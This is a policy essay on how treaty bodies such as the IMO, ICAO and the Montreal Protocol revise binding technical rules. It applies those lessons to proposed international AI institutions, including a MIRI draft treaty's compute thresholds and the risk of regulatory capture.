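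ICAO adopted its aircraft-tracking standard after Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014. A special meeting that May called for airlines to track their aircraft, and the Council later required position reports at least every 15 minutes for large passenger aircraft over oceans. ICAO gave airlines three years to prepare after adoption, although its treaty would have allowed about three months. The EU's equivalent rule began to apply 38 days after the ICAO standard did.

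ICAO can also act much faster. On 22 February 2016 the Council banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft, and the ban took effect 39 days later, on 1 April. The ban was in a detailed set of instructions below the annexes, which the Council can change without giving members a chance to disapprove. Even counting from the previous October, when an expert panel declined to recommend a ban, the change took less than six months. ICAO described the ban as temporary until safer packaging was available, but it stayed in force for years.

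The Montreal adjustment concerned HCFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and insulating foam. Several governments proposed a faster phase-out in March 2007, and at the annual meeting six months later the parties brought the main deadlines forward by about ten years, to 2020 for developed countries and 2030 for developing ones. They moved quickly partly because they already had a list of chemicals, a schedule and an expert panel that knew the alternatives. The first tighter limits did not apply until 2010, so companies had time to adapt.

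### Why the IMO slowed down

Before 2016, SOLAS amendments usually took effect soon after the minimum legal waiting period ended. Dates on Ísland.is, the Icelandic government's website, imply waits of about 18 to 20 months for amendments adopted between 2010 and 2014. The Maritime Safety Committee then decided that most amendments should take effect only every four years, starting on 1 January 2020.

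Under IMO's *Guidance on entry into force of amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2014), an amendment adopted less than 18 months before one of these dates has to wait for the next. An amendment adopted in June 2018 could take effect 18 months later, but one adopted in July 2018 had to wait about five and a half years. If adoptions are spread evenly over the cycle, the average wait is three and a half years. Amendments adopted in May 2016 took effect about 43 months later, in January 2020 (IMO's *SOLAS amendments entering into force 1 January 2020*).

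The guidance records that the committee first agreed on such a cycle at an earlier session and later let it lapse, but it gives no reason for either decision. The cycle was probably meant to reduce the burden of constant change, which requires governments to rewrite national law, inspectors to learn new rules, and shipyards to redesign ships. Structural amendments to SOLAS generally apply only to ships at an early stage of construction or ordered later, so without a cycle, a yard building identical ships over several years could face several versions of the rules.

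Shipping companies also seem to value a known date more than a distant one. BIMCO, the shipowners' association, calls a fixed date "a crucial element of providing certainty" in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), and says tacit acceptance provides one.

The cycle has exceptions. If existing rules are inadequate, members can act sooner after a serious accident or near miss that is likely to recur across much of the world's fleet. The codes for dangerous goods and solid bulk cargoes have their own schedules. The committee has used its discretion fairly freely. IMO's *SOLAS Consolidated Edition 2024 Supplement* (2026) contains amendments from three sessions that took effect on 1 January 2026, halfway between the regular dates of 2024 and 2028. New rules that year also required captains to report lost containers, according to IMO's *Raft of shipping rules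 in force from 1 January 2026*.

The IMO chose to make its ship-safety rules slower, though the law allowed it to keep the 18-month lag. A body with the power to revise AI rules in weeks might make the same choice if companies and national officials couldn't keep up with the changes. But the case for waiting is weaker for AI models than for ships, which last for decades. Even during the 18-month minimum, a capability that doubled every four months would grow more than twentyfold.

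### Laws that no voter can repeal

An amendment adopted in 2026 can bind a country whose parliament ratified SOLAS in 1980, even if none of its members then imagined such a rule and the current parliament has never debated it. If the country's officials miss the deadline to object, their silence counts as consent. Small countries with few maritime specialists are the most likely to be bound by accident.

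A small number of governments can also be enough to adopt an amendment. SOLAS requires only a third of parties to be present and two-thirds of those voting to agree, so in a treaty with 165 parties, 37 could adopt an amendment for all of them. At ICAO, 24 governments can adopt a standard, and 97 must register disapproval to stop it.

Voters can reverse a national law more easily than an international rule, because they can replace their own government but not the foreign governments whose votes they need to change the rule. Their ministers may even have preferred to make the rule abroad because the legislature at home would have rejected it. This lack of control matters even when the rules are called technical, since a technical parameter can decide whether an industry survives.

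This objection is serious, but the word "unelected" obscures it. Ships & Ports' *Trump Administration Opposes IMO Net-Zero Framework Ahead of Adoption Vote* uses the phrase "unelected UN body" in its account of the American position, but member governments, not staff, vote at the IMO. A country's voters can replace only their own government, which cannot change the decision alone.

### Two American refusals

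A US appeals court dealt with part of this problem in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006). The Montreal Protocol had ended production of methyl bromide, a pesticide, in developed countries from 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical. In 2004 the parties allowed the United States about 8,900 tonnes for 2005 and set conditions, including that countries should use existing stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), arguing that the agency had allowed more new production than those conditions permitted.

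The court ruled against the group, holding that the parties' decisions were political commitments between governments, not laws that American judges could enforce. If they were laws, Congress would have given an international body the power to legislate for the United States, which the court thought would raise serious constitutional questions.

However, the case concerned a decision on exemptions, not an adjustment to the phase-out schedule. For schedules, Congress had answered the objection in the Clean Air Act, which requires the EPA to speed up its own phase-out when the parties speed up theirs. An elected legislature can agree by law to follow an international body's future decisions on a narrow subject, and can later repeal that law. The ruling makes a treaty body's decisions less reliable for other countries, because US courts may decline to enforce commitments that bind the United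 States internationally.

The second refusal concerned the International Health Regulations, under which countries report outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). Governments had proposed more than 300 changes by late 2022, and the WHO's members adopted a final package by consensus on 1 June 2024. Each state had until 19 July 2025 to reject it. The United States rejected it on 18 July, arguing that the changes would give the WHO too much influence over American health policy. The package took effect for most other countries on 19 September, 475 days after adoption.

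Some American criticism overstated the WHO's powers. The regulations define its emergency recommendations as non-binding advice, so the WHO can't order a lockdown. The dispute is still good evidence that an opt-out can work. The Biden administration joined the consensus on the amendments, but after Americans elected a different president, his government rejected them before they bound the country. The United States had itself proposed shortening the amendment timetable in 2022. If the deadline had fallen before the new government took office, that government would have been too late to reject the amendments.

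### The shipping carbon price

The IMO's Net-Zero Framework is a harder test of this kind of amendment. It would limit the greenhouse gases that ships emit per unit of energy and charge ships that exceed the limits. The money would go into a fund for cleaner fuels and for poorer countries. The Maritime Executive's *Trump Takes Aim at IMO and the Net Zero Framework* puts the expected revenue at $10–15 billion a year.

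Members approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16 and planned to adopt it that October as an amendment to MARPOL. The Maritime Executive reports that before the October meeting, US cabinet members threatened supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions, and individual foreign officials with sanctions.

At the meeting, the United States proposed replacing tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance, which would require two-thirds of the parties to confirm in writing. *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* (Lloyd's List) reports that the Americans considered the slower process appropriate for such a divisive proposal. Most countries that spoke wanted to keep the usual procedure, and Brazil said explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work". The World Shipping Council, an industry group, warned of delays lasting "years or decades".

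The change would also have caused problems with the draft's fixed dates, which, according to BIMCO, began immediately after the normal 16-month wait. If written acceptances had taken longer, some duties could have started before the amendment was in force, and BIMCO feared that they might become retroactive.

Members never voted on the American proposal. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year, and governments agreed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero*. China, India and Kenya, which had supported the draft in April, voted for delay. Three routine pollution amendments were also delayed because members had put them in the same package as the framework.

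In March 2026 the United States repeated its demand in writing. Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap net zero framework after formal submission* quotes the US view that tacit acceptance was "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue". An American official had already warned that the IMO's future was at risk if it did not use explicit acceptance (The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Will Stick With the IMO* (2026)).

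The environment committee met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and did not adopt the framework. It approved a weaker compromise as the basis for further talks, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The compromise would begin with one emissions target instead of two, leave the level of that target unspecified, and let companies meet their obligations by investing in shipping projects. Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* reports that adoption is now due in October 2027 and that members would first have to approve any replacement text in April.

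If members meet that date, the 16-month minimum would end in February 2029. The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal* likewise estimates that carbon pricing cannot begin before 2029. The entire two-year delay comes before adoption. Tacit acceptance can stop governments from blocking an amendment by doing nothing, but it can't create a majority for the amendment or protect it from outside pressure. The United States had no formal veto at the IMO like the one Russia has in Wassenaar, but it achieved much the same result through allies and threats.

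Because there is no rule, shipowners are ordering vessels and engines without knowing what their emissions will cost. Before the December meeting, nine shipping associations asked governments for regulations that would apply worldwide, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO emissions deal slips towards 2027 as Cyprus shipowners are left waiting* (2026).

### Prior consent and its limits

Defenders of these procedures reply that governments consented when they joined. A parliament that ratifies SOLAS also ratifies Article VIII, including the rule on silence, just as a parliament that creates a national regulator accepts rules it hasn't yet seen. This reply works best when the original treaty limits what members can change. An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol can change the timetable for a listed chemical but can't add a new chemical. When the parties wanted to control HFCs, a group of refrigerants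 whose main harm is warming the climate, they needed the Kigali Amendment of October 2016, which each country had to ratify. The United States took six years to do so.

The limits of MARPOL are less clear. Several delegations argued in November 2026 that mandatory payments fell outside the relevant annex, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). The IMO's legal staff had advised that the parties could include them. Even if the lawyers were right, a state that joined a treaty on ship pollution may not have expected it to create a multibillion-dollar fund. The American objection is persuasive on this point, although the parties could have separated the fund from the emissions limits and used tacit acceptance only for the limits. Prior consent to future amendments is much easier to defend for a body that can change thresholds and test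 methods than for one that can also raise money.

Withdrawal is the last safeguard, but a state that leaves SOLAS to avoid one amendment also loses the rules it likes. A threat to withdraw is most credible from a large country. The United States left the WHO in January 2026 but stayed in the IMO to oppose the framework as a member. A small country that depends on foreign ships has no comparable leverage, so the option to withdraw protects its sovereignty less.

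### What an opt-out costs everyone else

Opt-outs address the sovereignty objection more directly, but they leave countries with different rules. Under SOLAS, a state that objects to an amendment in time is not bound by it. Other parties can then refuse to recognise its ships' certificates on that subject, so shipowners may have to meet the new rule anyway if they want to use foreign ports. This keeps the rules fairly uniform but makes the opt-out less useful. SOLAS also lets a state postpone applying an amendment for up to a year, during which others must accept its certificates. Postponement makes the rules less uniform than an objection does, but only temporarily.

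Similarly, in aviation, countries need to recognise each other's aircraft and crew certificates only if the certificates meet the international minimum standards, which gives states a reason to follow those standards. But a state can depart from a standard without telling ICAO, and other countries may then not know which rules a foreign airline follows.

The health regulations impose a weaker penalty for opting out. Most countries have followed the amended text since September 2025, but the United States has not accepted it. The amendments created a higher level of alert, a "pandemic emergency", and countries that rejected them have no duties tied to it. An outbreak can still spread between the two groups, so opting out can also harm the countries that accepted the amendments.

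The Montreal Protocol avoids these differences by not allowing opt-outs, but only for chemicals its parties have already agreed to control. Rules can also differ between regions when countries fail to agree on global ones. The EU already has its own emissions rules for shipping, and the Union of Greek Shipowners, quoted by Shipping Telegraph, warned that regional measures would distort competition without a workable global agreement.

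Opt-outs would probably reduce uniformity more for AI rules than they do for ship rules. A ship that doesn't meet a standard eventually has to enter another country's port, where officials can inspect it. But a developer in a state that had opted out could sell access to its model over the internet or publish the weights, and its customers' governments would have no equivalent of a port inspection.

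## Proposals for an international AI technical body

Rules on ships, aircraft and ozone can change without new ratification because governments agreed to that in earlier treaties. No international body has similar power over AI. Scientists, companies and heads of government have proposed new AI institutions since 2025, but most of their proposals don't include the power to revise binding rules.

### Advice, standards, verification and revision

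An international body can advise governments, set standards, verify compliance, or revise binding rules. Advice and testing help governments notice sooner that a rule is out of date, but they don't shorten the negotiation that follows. To shorten it, states would have to give the body delegated revision authority, which is the power to change binding technical rules without a new treaty or ratification.

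The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI only advises. The General Assembly created the 40-member panel in August 2025 and asked it for annual reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the panel released a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control on 21 September 2026.

The same day, 22 leaders published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They did not say who would set or change those thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding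 and creates no agency.

Convening states when a model crosses a threshold could still save time, although the states would then have to agree on what to do. This institution could call a meeting within days, while Wassenaar members make their decisions in December regardless of what happens during the year.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA mainly verifies compliance. When its board approved stronger nuclear inspection rules in 1997, they bound only the states that separately accepted them. An AI agency built the same way could discover that a control-list threshold was obsolete and have no power to change it.

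On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a more specific request for a body that would set containment standards for models with advanced cyber skills and keep a register of serious security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They also wanted developers to keep these models disconnected from outside networks at first. Their proposal comes closest to giving a body the power to revise standards, because they considered voluntary commitments inadequate, and a body that sets compulsory standards could presumably update them. However, the reported demands include no procedure for doing so.

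The Paris text of 9 November relies on companies instead. Libnanews (2026) reports that seven of them, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. Non-sensitive test results would go into a public directory. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties.

| Text | Advice | Standards | Verification | Power to revise binding rules |
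|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Yes | No | No | No |
| Call by 22 leaders | Not its main purpose | To be explored | To be explored | Not requested |
| Scientists' letter | Not its main purpose | Yes, on containment | Independent oversight and an incident register | Not requested |
| Paris text | Public test results | Company promises | Independent evaluations | Not requested |

None of the four texts asks for an international body that can revise binding rules. In September 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff at leading AI companies, called for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. A year later, about three months before that deadline, the 22 leaders asked states to explore creating an institution.

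### The draft agreement and its thresholds

A draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States does include the power to make revisions. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting AI development, possibly for decades, well before it produces a system able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They acknowledge that governments aren't currently willing to agree to this, and they call their numbers guesses that need further study.

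The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use:

- A run above 10<sup>24</sup> is illegal.
- A run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> needs advance approval and may use only techniques on an official list.
- A run below 10<sup>22</sup> needs no approval.

Developers could also add no more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations of further training to a model that already existed when the agreement took effect.

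These thresholds are very low. The limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the one in the abandoned US entry for model weights. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10<sup>24</sup> by mid-2025. A group of chips outside a monitored facility could have at most the computing power of 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues estimate that a group that size would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>.

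Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose a low number partly to leave room for more efficient methods. This is the same idea as the safety buffer Davidson and colleagues proposed for gains from elicitation.

### Who could change a threshold

A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, would run the agreement. An Executive Council would sit above it, with the United States and China as its only members at first. The Council would appoint the Director-General for four years and could dismiss them. It would decide only by consensus, so each member would have a veto.

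| Change | Who makes it | When it takes effect | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency change to a threshold (Article III) | Director-General | Immediately, for 30 days | Either Council member can prevent an extension |
| Ordinary change to a threshold (Articles III and IV) | Technical body | No deadline | Either Council member |
| Exemption for an activity considered safe, even above 10<sup>24</sup> (Article IV) | Technical body | No deadline | Either Council member |
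| Amendment to the agreement itself (Article XIV) | Council | As soon as the Council agrees | Either Council member |

The Director-General may use the emergency power only for time-sensitive changes where "inaction poses a security risk". These can include changes to the permitted size of unmonitored chip clusters and the boundaries of banned research. A change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

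The procedure for ordinary changes is less clear. Article III has the technical body "propose" changes to definitions and safeguards, which suggests they take effect only once the Council approves them. Article IV allows the body to "modify" the thresholds, and Article XIV describes such changes as subject to a veto, which suggests they take effect unless someone objects. Under the first reading, a government could block a change simply by not replying, as happened at the IMO before it adopted tacit acceptance.

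Neither reading includes a time limit for the Council. Elsewhere the draft sets short deadlines. A government accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours, and must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council calling for a challenge inspection. Scher and colleagues could easily add a deadline for vetoes, and probably should, since they want the technical body to decide quickly.

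All other countries would have less say than they do in the treaties covered so far. They could recommend amendments, but the Council wouldn't have to adopt them, and it could amend the agreement without their votes. They couldn't opt out of amendments. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its larger chip clusters, and other states could still use force against it if they had credible evidence that it was developing superintelligence. Because two governments can rewrite the treaty's basic terms, it is hard to accept the usual reply to the sovereignty objection, that states consented when they joined.

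### An invented revision from start to finish

Suppose that on 1 March the technical body learns of a new harness that makes models perform as if they had five times as much training compute. A model trained with 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations now performs like one trained with 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, twice the legal limit. The list of approved techniques doesn't help, because it covers only methods that change a model's parameters, which a harness doesn't do.

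The Director-General would have to lower the limit fivefold, to 2 × 10<sup>23</sup>, to restore the original margin. If testing takes two weeks, the new limit can take effect on 15 March. Unless both the United States and China approve it, the new limit lapses on 14 April and the limit returns to 10<sup>24</sup>.

Council approval is the slowest step in the draft's procedure. Testing depends on staff and computing power, which money can buy, and emergency changes take effect immediately, but no procedure can make two rival governments agree. The Council needs the consent of only two states, compared with 42 for Wassenaar, but those two have the most to lose from limits on AI and the least trust in each other.

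The draft has other ways to stop a dangerous training run. The technical body can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. Every run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> also needs written approval from American and Chinese on-site inspectors, and either side may refuse. China could still block individual runs after 14 April. Revising the general rule quickly would matter less under this agreement than under an export control list, where unlisted products usually need no permission.

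The lower limit and the inspectors would do little about the existing model, which anyone with a copy of the weights could use with the new harness. The draft mainly controls training, and it warns that governing what people do with finished models would need more intrusive measures.

How often the thresholds need revision depends on how fast training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. To keep the same capability under control, a threshold has to fall at the same rate:

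*T*(*t*) = *T*<sub>0</sub> / 3<sup>*t*</sup>

where *T*<sub>0</sub> is the original threshold and *t* is the time in years.

| Time between revisions | Required cut in the threshold | 10<sup>24</sup> becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.09-fold | 9.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Two months | 1.2-fold | 8.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| One year | 3-fold | 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Three years | 27-fold | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

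After a little over four years, the limit for banned training would have fallen to 10<sup>22</sup> operations, where monitoring currently begins. Ordinary monthly change is too small to require a 30-day emergency power. Sudden advances are harder to handle. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the necessary operations about sevenfold, according to an estimate cited in the paper.

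The draft would also ban most research into more efficient methods, so if the ban worked, the threshold would need to be lowered far less often. Scher and colleagues therefore solve much of the speed problem by slowing AI down. A body that regulated AI while companies kept releasing new models would have a much harder job, and the draft's short emergency procedure is weak evidence that such a body could keep up.

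### A treaty that allows development

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder treaty. Developers could exceed a compute threshold but would come under strict oversight, including audits of the model and of the company's information security and management. An international network of institutes like the UK's AISI could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

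This relies less on the threshold, which would only select models for examination. The institutes would then decide about each one. If an audited model turned out to be dangerous, they could stop work on it without asking governments to change the threshold. But a dangerous model below the threshold would not be audited, so someone would still have to revise the threshold.

Pausing a model because of test results is also difficult, since testers can't yet say with confidence that a system is safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous skills is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Other researchers would make developers prove that their models are safe. Under that rule, an inconclusive test would support a pause, and the institutes could act much sooner.

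The institutes would also need a rule on whether they can stop foreign companies' training runs. The US government would object if the British institute could stop an American company's run, but if the American institute alone could do so, the network would add little to national regulation.

Other proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues would revise their thresholds on a schedule. Miotti and Wasil would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review a threshold of 10<sup>21</sup> operations. Heim and Koessler, writing about compute thresholds in general, suggest revising them as often as every couple of months. At the rate in the table, a threshold would be off by a factor of three just before a yearly revision, but by only 20% if it were revised every two months. Diplomats can't realistically hold a treaty conference that often, so a schedule like Heim and Koessler's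 would require a technical body with delegated power.

### What governments want

The United States has opposed such a body more openly than any other government. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his country rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the members of the UN scientific panel, while 117 countries voted in favour. Since the United States opposed a panel that only advises, it is unlikely to accept a body that can change American law.

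Neither the United States nor China signed the 22-leader call. Britain and France weren't on the original list either, although both took part in the Paris meeting in November. None of the developers that led Epoch AI's index over the previous year is headquartered in a signatory country. The signatories still have some leverage, because they include the European Commission, which controls access to a large market, and the Netherlands, where ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips.

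The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that senior American and Chinese officials met on 20 September and promised further talks on AI safety. Axios reports that after their presidents met later that week, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. So Washington seems more willing to deal with Beijing directly than through the UN. Direct talks are a little closer to the two-member Council in the MIRI draft than to the institution the 22 leaders wanted, but the two governments have only agreed to talk.

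In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China's proposals emphasise sharing technology, coordinating standards and giving developing countries more influence. They would not give a technical body the power to limit Chinese models. China objects to export controls on chips, so it would probably want any agreement on AI limits to relax those controls.

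Supporters of international cooperation disagree about how much they need. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the 22-leader call. Less than three weeks later, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. After the Paris meeting, Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi supported closer technical exchanges but stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered AISI's expertise and planned to make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call and, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to work with the scientific panel.

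The campaign group AlgorithmWatch thinks a new institution would be a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wanted Europe and the United States to enforce existing laws, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions.

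Spielkamp is probably right about how long an agreement would take. Scher and colleagues mention that the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Enforcing existing law would help immediately, and governments can do that while they negotiate. But a European fine does little about a model developed and published by a company with no business in Europe. The 22 leaders' proposal would help somewhat in that case, if the company's home country took part.

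### Dependence on the companies

Regulatory capture occurs when those a regulator oversees, or another narrow interest, steer its decisions against its public purpose. An AI body would be especially vulnerable because AI companies have most of the models, data and experts it needs.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading developers employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building frontier models. An international body would have to hire from this group or from people who hope to join it. Its staff would know the companies' engineers personally, and many would expect to work for the companies later. Even honest staff could easily come to take the companies' problems more seriously than the public's.

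*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 described advocacy, 10 described influence over academic research, and nine described control over the information officials receive. The experts worried mainly about weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favor some goals too heavily over others. The study records what a small group of experts believed and doesn't measure whether lobbying changed any policy. Still, its findings suggest that a captured technical body might simply keep asking for more evidence and never make an obviously corrupt decision.

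Companies can also ask for stricter rules that would hurt their competitors more than themselves. A $5 million audit would add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 50% to the cost of a $10 million one, so a large developer might support an audit threshold low enough to include its smaller rivals. A company with unusually efficient methods would prefer a compute threshold to a capability test because it could stay under the threshold. A company that sells only hosted models would gain from strict rules on open weights. Each could make a sincere safety argument for the rule that suits it.

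The MIRI draft would protect existing leaders even without lobbying, because companies could continue to run models they had trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, but a newcomer couldn't train an equivalent. The exemption clause is another obvious target for lobbying, since a developer that persuaded the technical body that its project was safe could legally train above the limit.

Several companies already want a say in designing an international institution. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI called in June 2026 for an organisation that would let countries coordinate, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Anthropic had said a week earlier that slowing global development would probably be good if it were possible. A coordinated slowdown would restrict both companies, so their support isn't entirely self-serving, but it would also reduce the risk that a competitor overtakes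 them. Governments should therefore hear from people who don't sell AI before they agree on the terms of a slowdown.

### Dominance by states

Companies can influence an international body through its members, as they have at the IMO. InfluenceMap, a research group in London, reported in 2017 that 31% of the countries at one IMO environment meeting had business representatives in their delegations. Some small states let private firms run their ship registries, and staff of those firms have represented those states at the IMO. Registries have considerable weight there because a state's merchant tonnage counts when it objects to a SOLAS amendment.

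Business representatives in a delegation aren't proof of industry capture, since they understand ships and many governments have few experts of their own. In the dispute over the shipping carbon price, American threats seem to have done more than corporate lobbying to delay the decision. A powerful state could still control a body that excluded every company.

The MIRI draft would make this almost certain. The United States and China would appoint the Director-General and pay the regular budget, and they could veto any decision. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that the two countries lead in AI and that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer countries must consent. Both points are reasonable, but the draft gives the two governments powers over everyone else's AI that would be easy to abuse.

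Under the draft, a French company that wants to train a medical model with 10<sup>23</sup> operations must show officials all its training code and data before it starts. The technical body passes information about the run to the American and Chinese governments, which have a right to everything the body receives. An American or Chinese inspector can then refuse permission, and the clause that allows this doesn't restrict the grounds for refusal. If France complains, the dispute goes to a Council where the inspector's country can block any decision. The draft has confidentiality rules and bars inspectors from taking data away, but the company might reasonably doubt that these rules would protect it from American and Chinese competitors.

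### Remedies for capture

The most useful remedy is the ability to test models without relying on the developer's results. Under the MIRI draft, officials would run their own tests at the technical body's premises or other monitored sites, making it harder for companies to hide a dangerous result or choose a favourable token budget. The body would need guaranteed access as well as staff, but under the Paris text, access depends on companies keeping their promises. The OPCW's scientists had a similar problem in 2011, when they couldn't confirm the published Novichok structures.

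Testing capacity does less to counter pressure from governments, which can ignore results they dislike. Doing so would be more embarrassing if the technical body had to publish its proposed threshold, the main evidence and each Council member's vote, because any veto would then be public. The MIRI draft normally requires a public explanation from a state that attacks a data centre, but not from the Director-General for changing a threshold. The body would have to keep some details secret, such as a working method for misusing a model. It could still publish the general finding and give the details to the affected developers, which would be more information than Anthropic received in June 2026.

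The body should certainly have rules on conflicts of interest, which are easy to adopt, but strict ones would shut out needed expertise. A ban on hiring anyone who had worked for a leading developer in the past five years would exclude most people who know how to build frontier models. Staff could instead sell their shares, stay out of decisions about former employers, and wait a year or two before returning to the industry. The body would have to pay well enough for people to accept these terms. Similar rules should apply to national delegates, or companies could use delegations to influence the AI body, as they have at the IMO.

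An expiry date can keep a rule under review, as with the 2020 geospatial entry, but it also helps anyone who wants the rule gone. Under the MIRI draft, either government can let an emergency limit lapse after 30 days by doing nothing, so a developer with allies in one government could end the limit by delaying a vote for only a few weeks. Training runs can take months, so a company could also wait for the limit to expire. Expiry dates are much safer for exemptions, because the company that benefits has to make its case again.

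The body could instead have the power to tighten a threshold on its own but need government approval to loosen it. Anyone lobbying for weaker rules would then have to persuade governments as well as technical staff. This is the reverse of the abandoned US entry for model weights, whose threshold could rise automatically, loosening the control, but could not automatically fall.

Under this remedy, companies could still lobby for tighter limits that hurt their rivals, and obsolete limits could stay in force for years, as some have on the nuclear export lists. A maximum cut per year and a required public test result would reduce the lobbying problem. Scheduled votes on loosening would help with obsolete limits, as long as governments held the votes. Firms would also need notice of ordinary changes, given what sudden ones have cost them.

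The rule on Council approval would have to change too. In the invented case, a lower limit that one government supported and the other opposed expired on 14 April. If an emergency cut stayed in force until both governments voted to remove it, the objecting government would have to persuade the other to lift it, and would probably refuse to join on those terms unless the treaty restricted the cuts the Director-General could make. A fivefold cut that lasted six months, followed by a vote among a larger group of states, might be acceptable to more governments, and it would give the technical body time to check whether the harness worked as well as it first seemed to.
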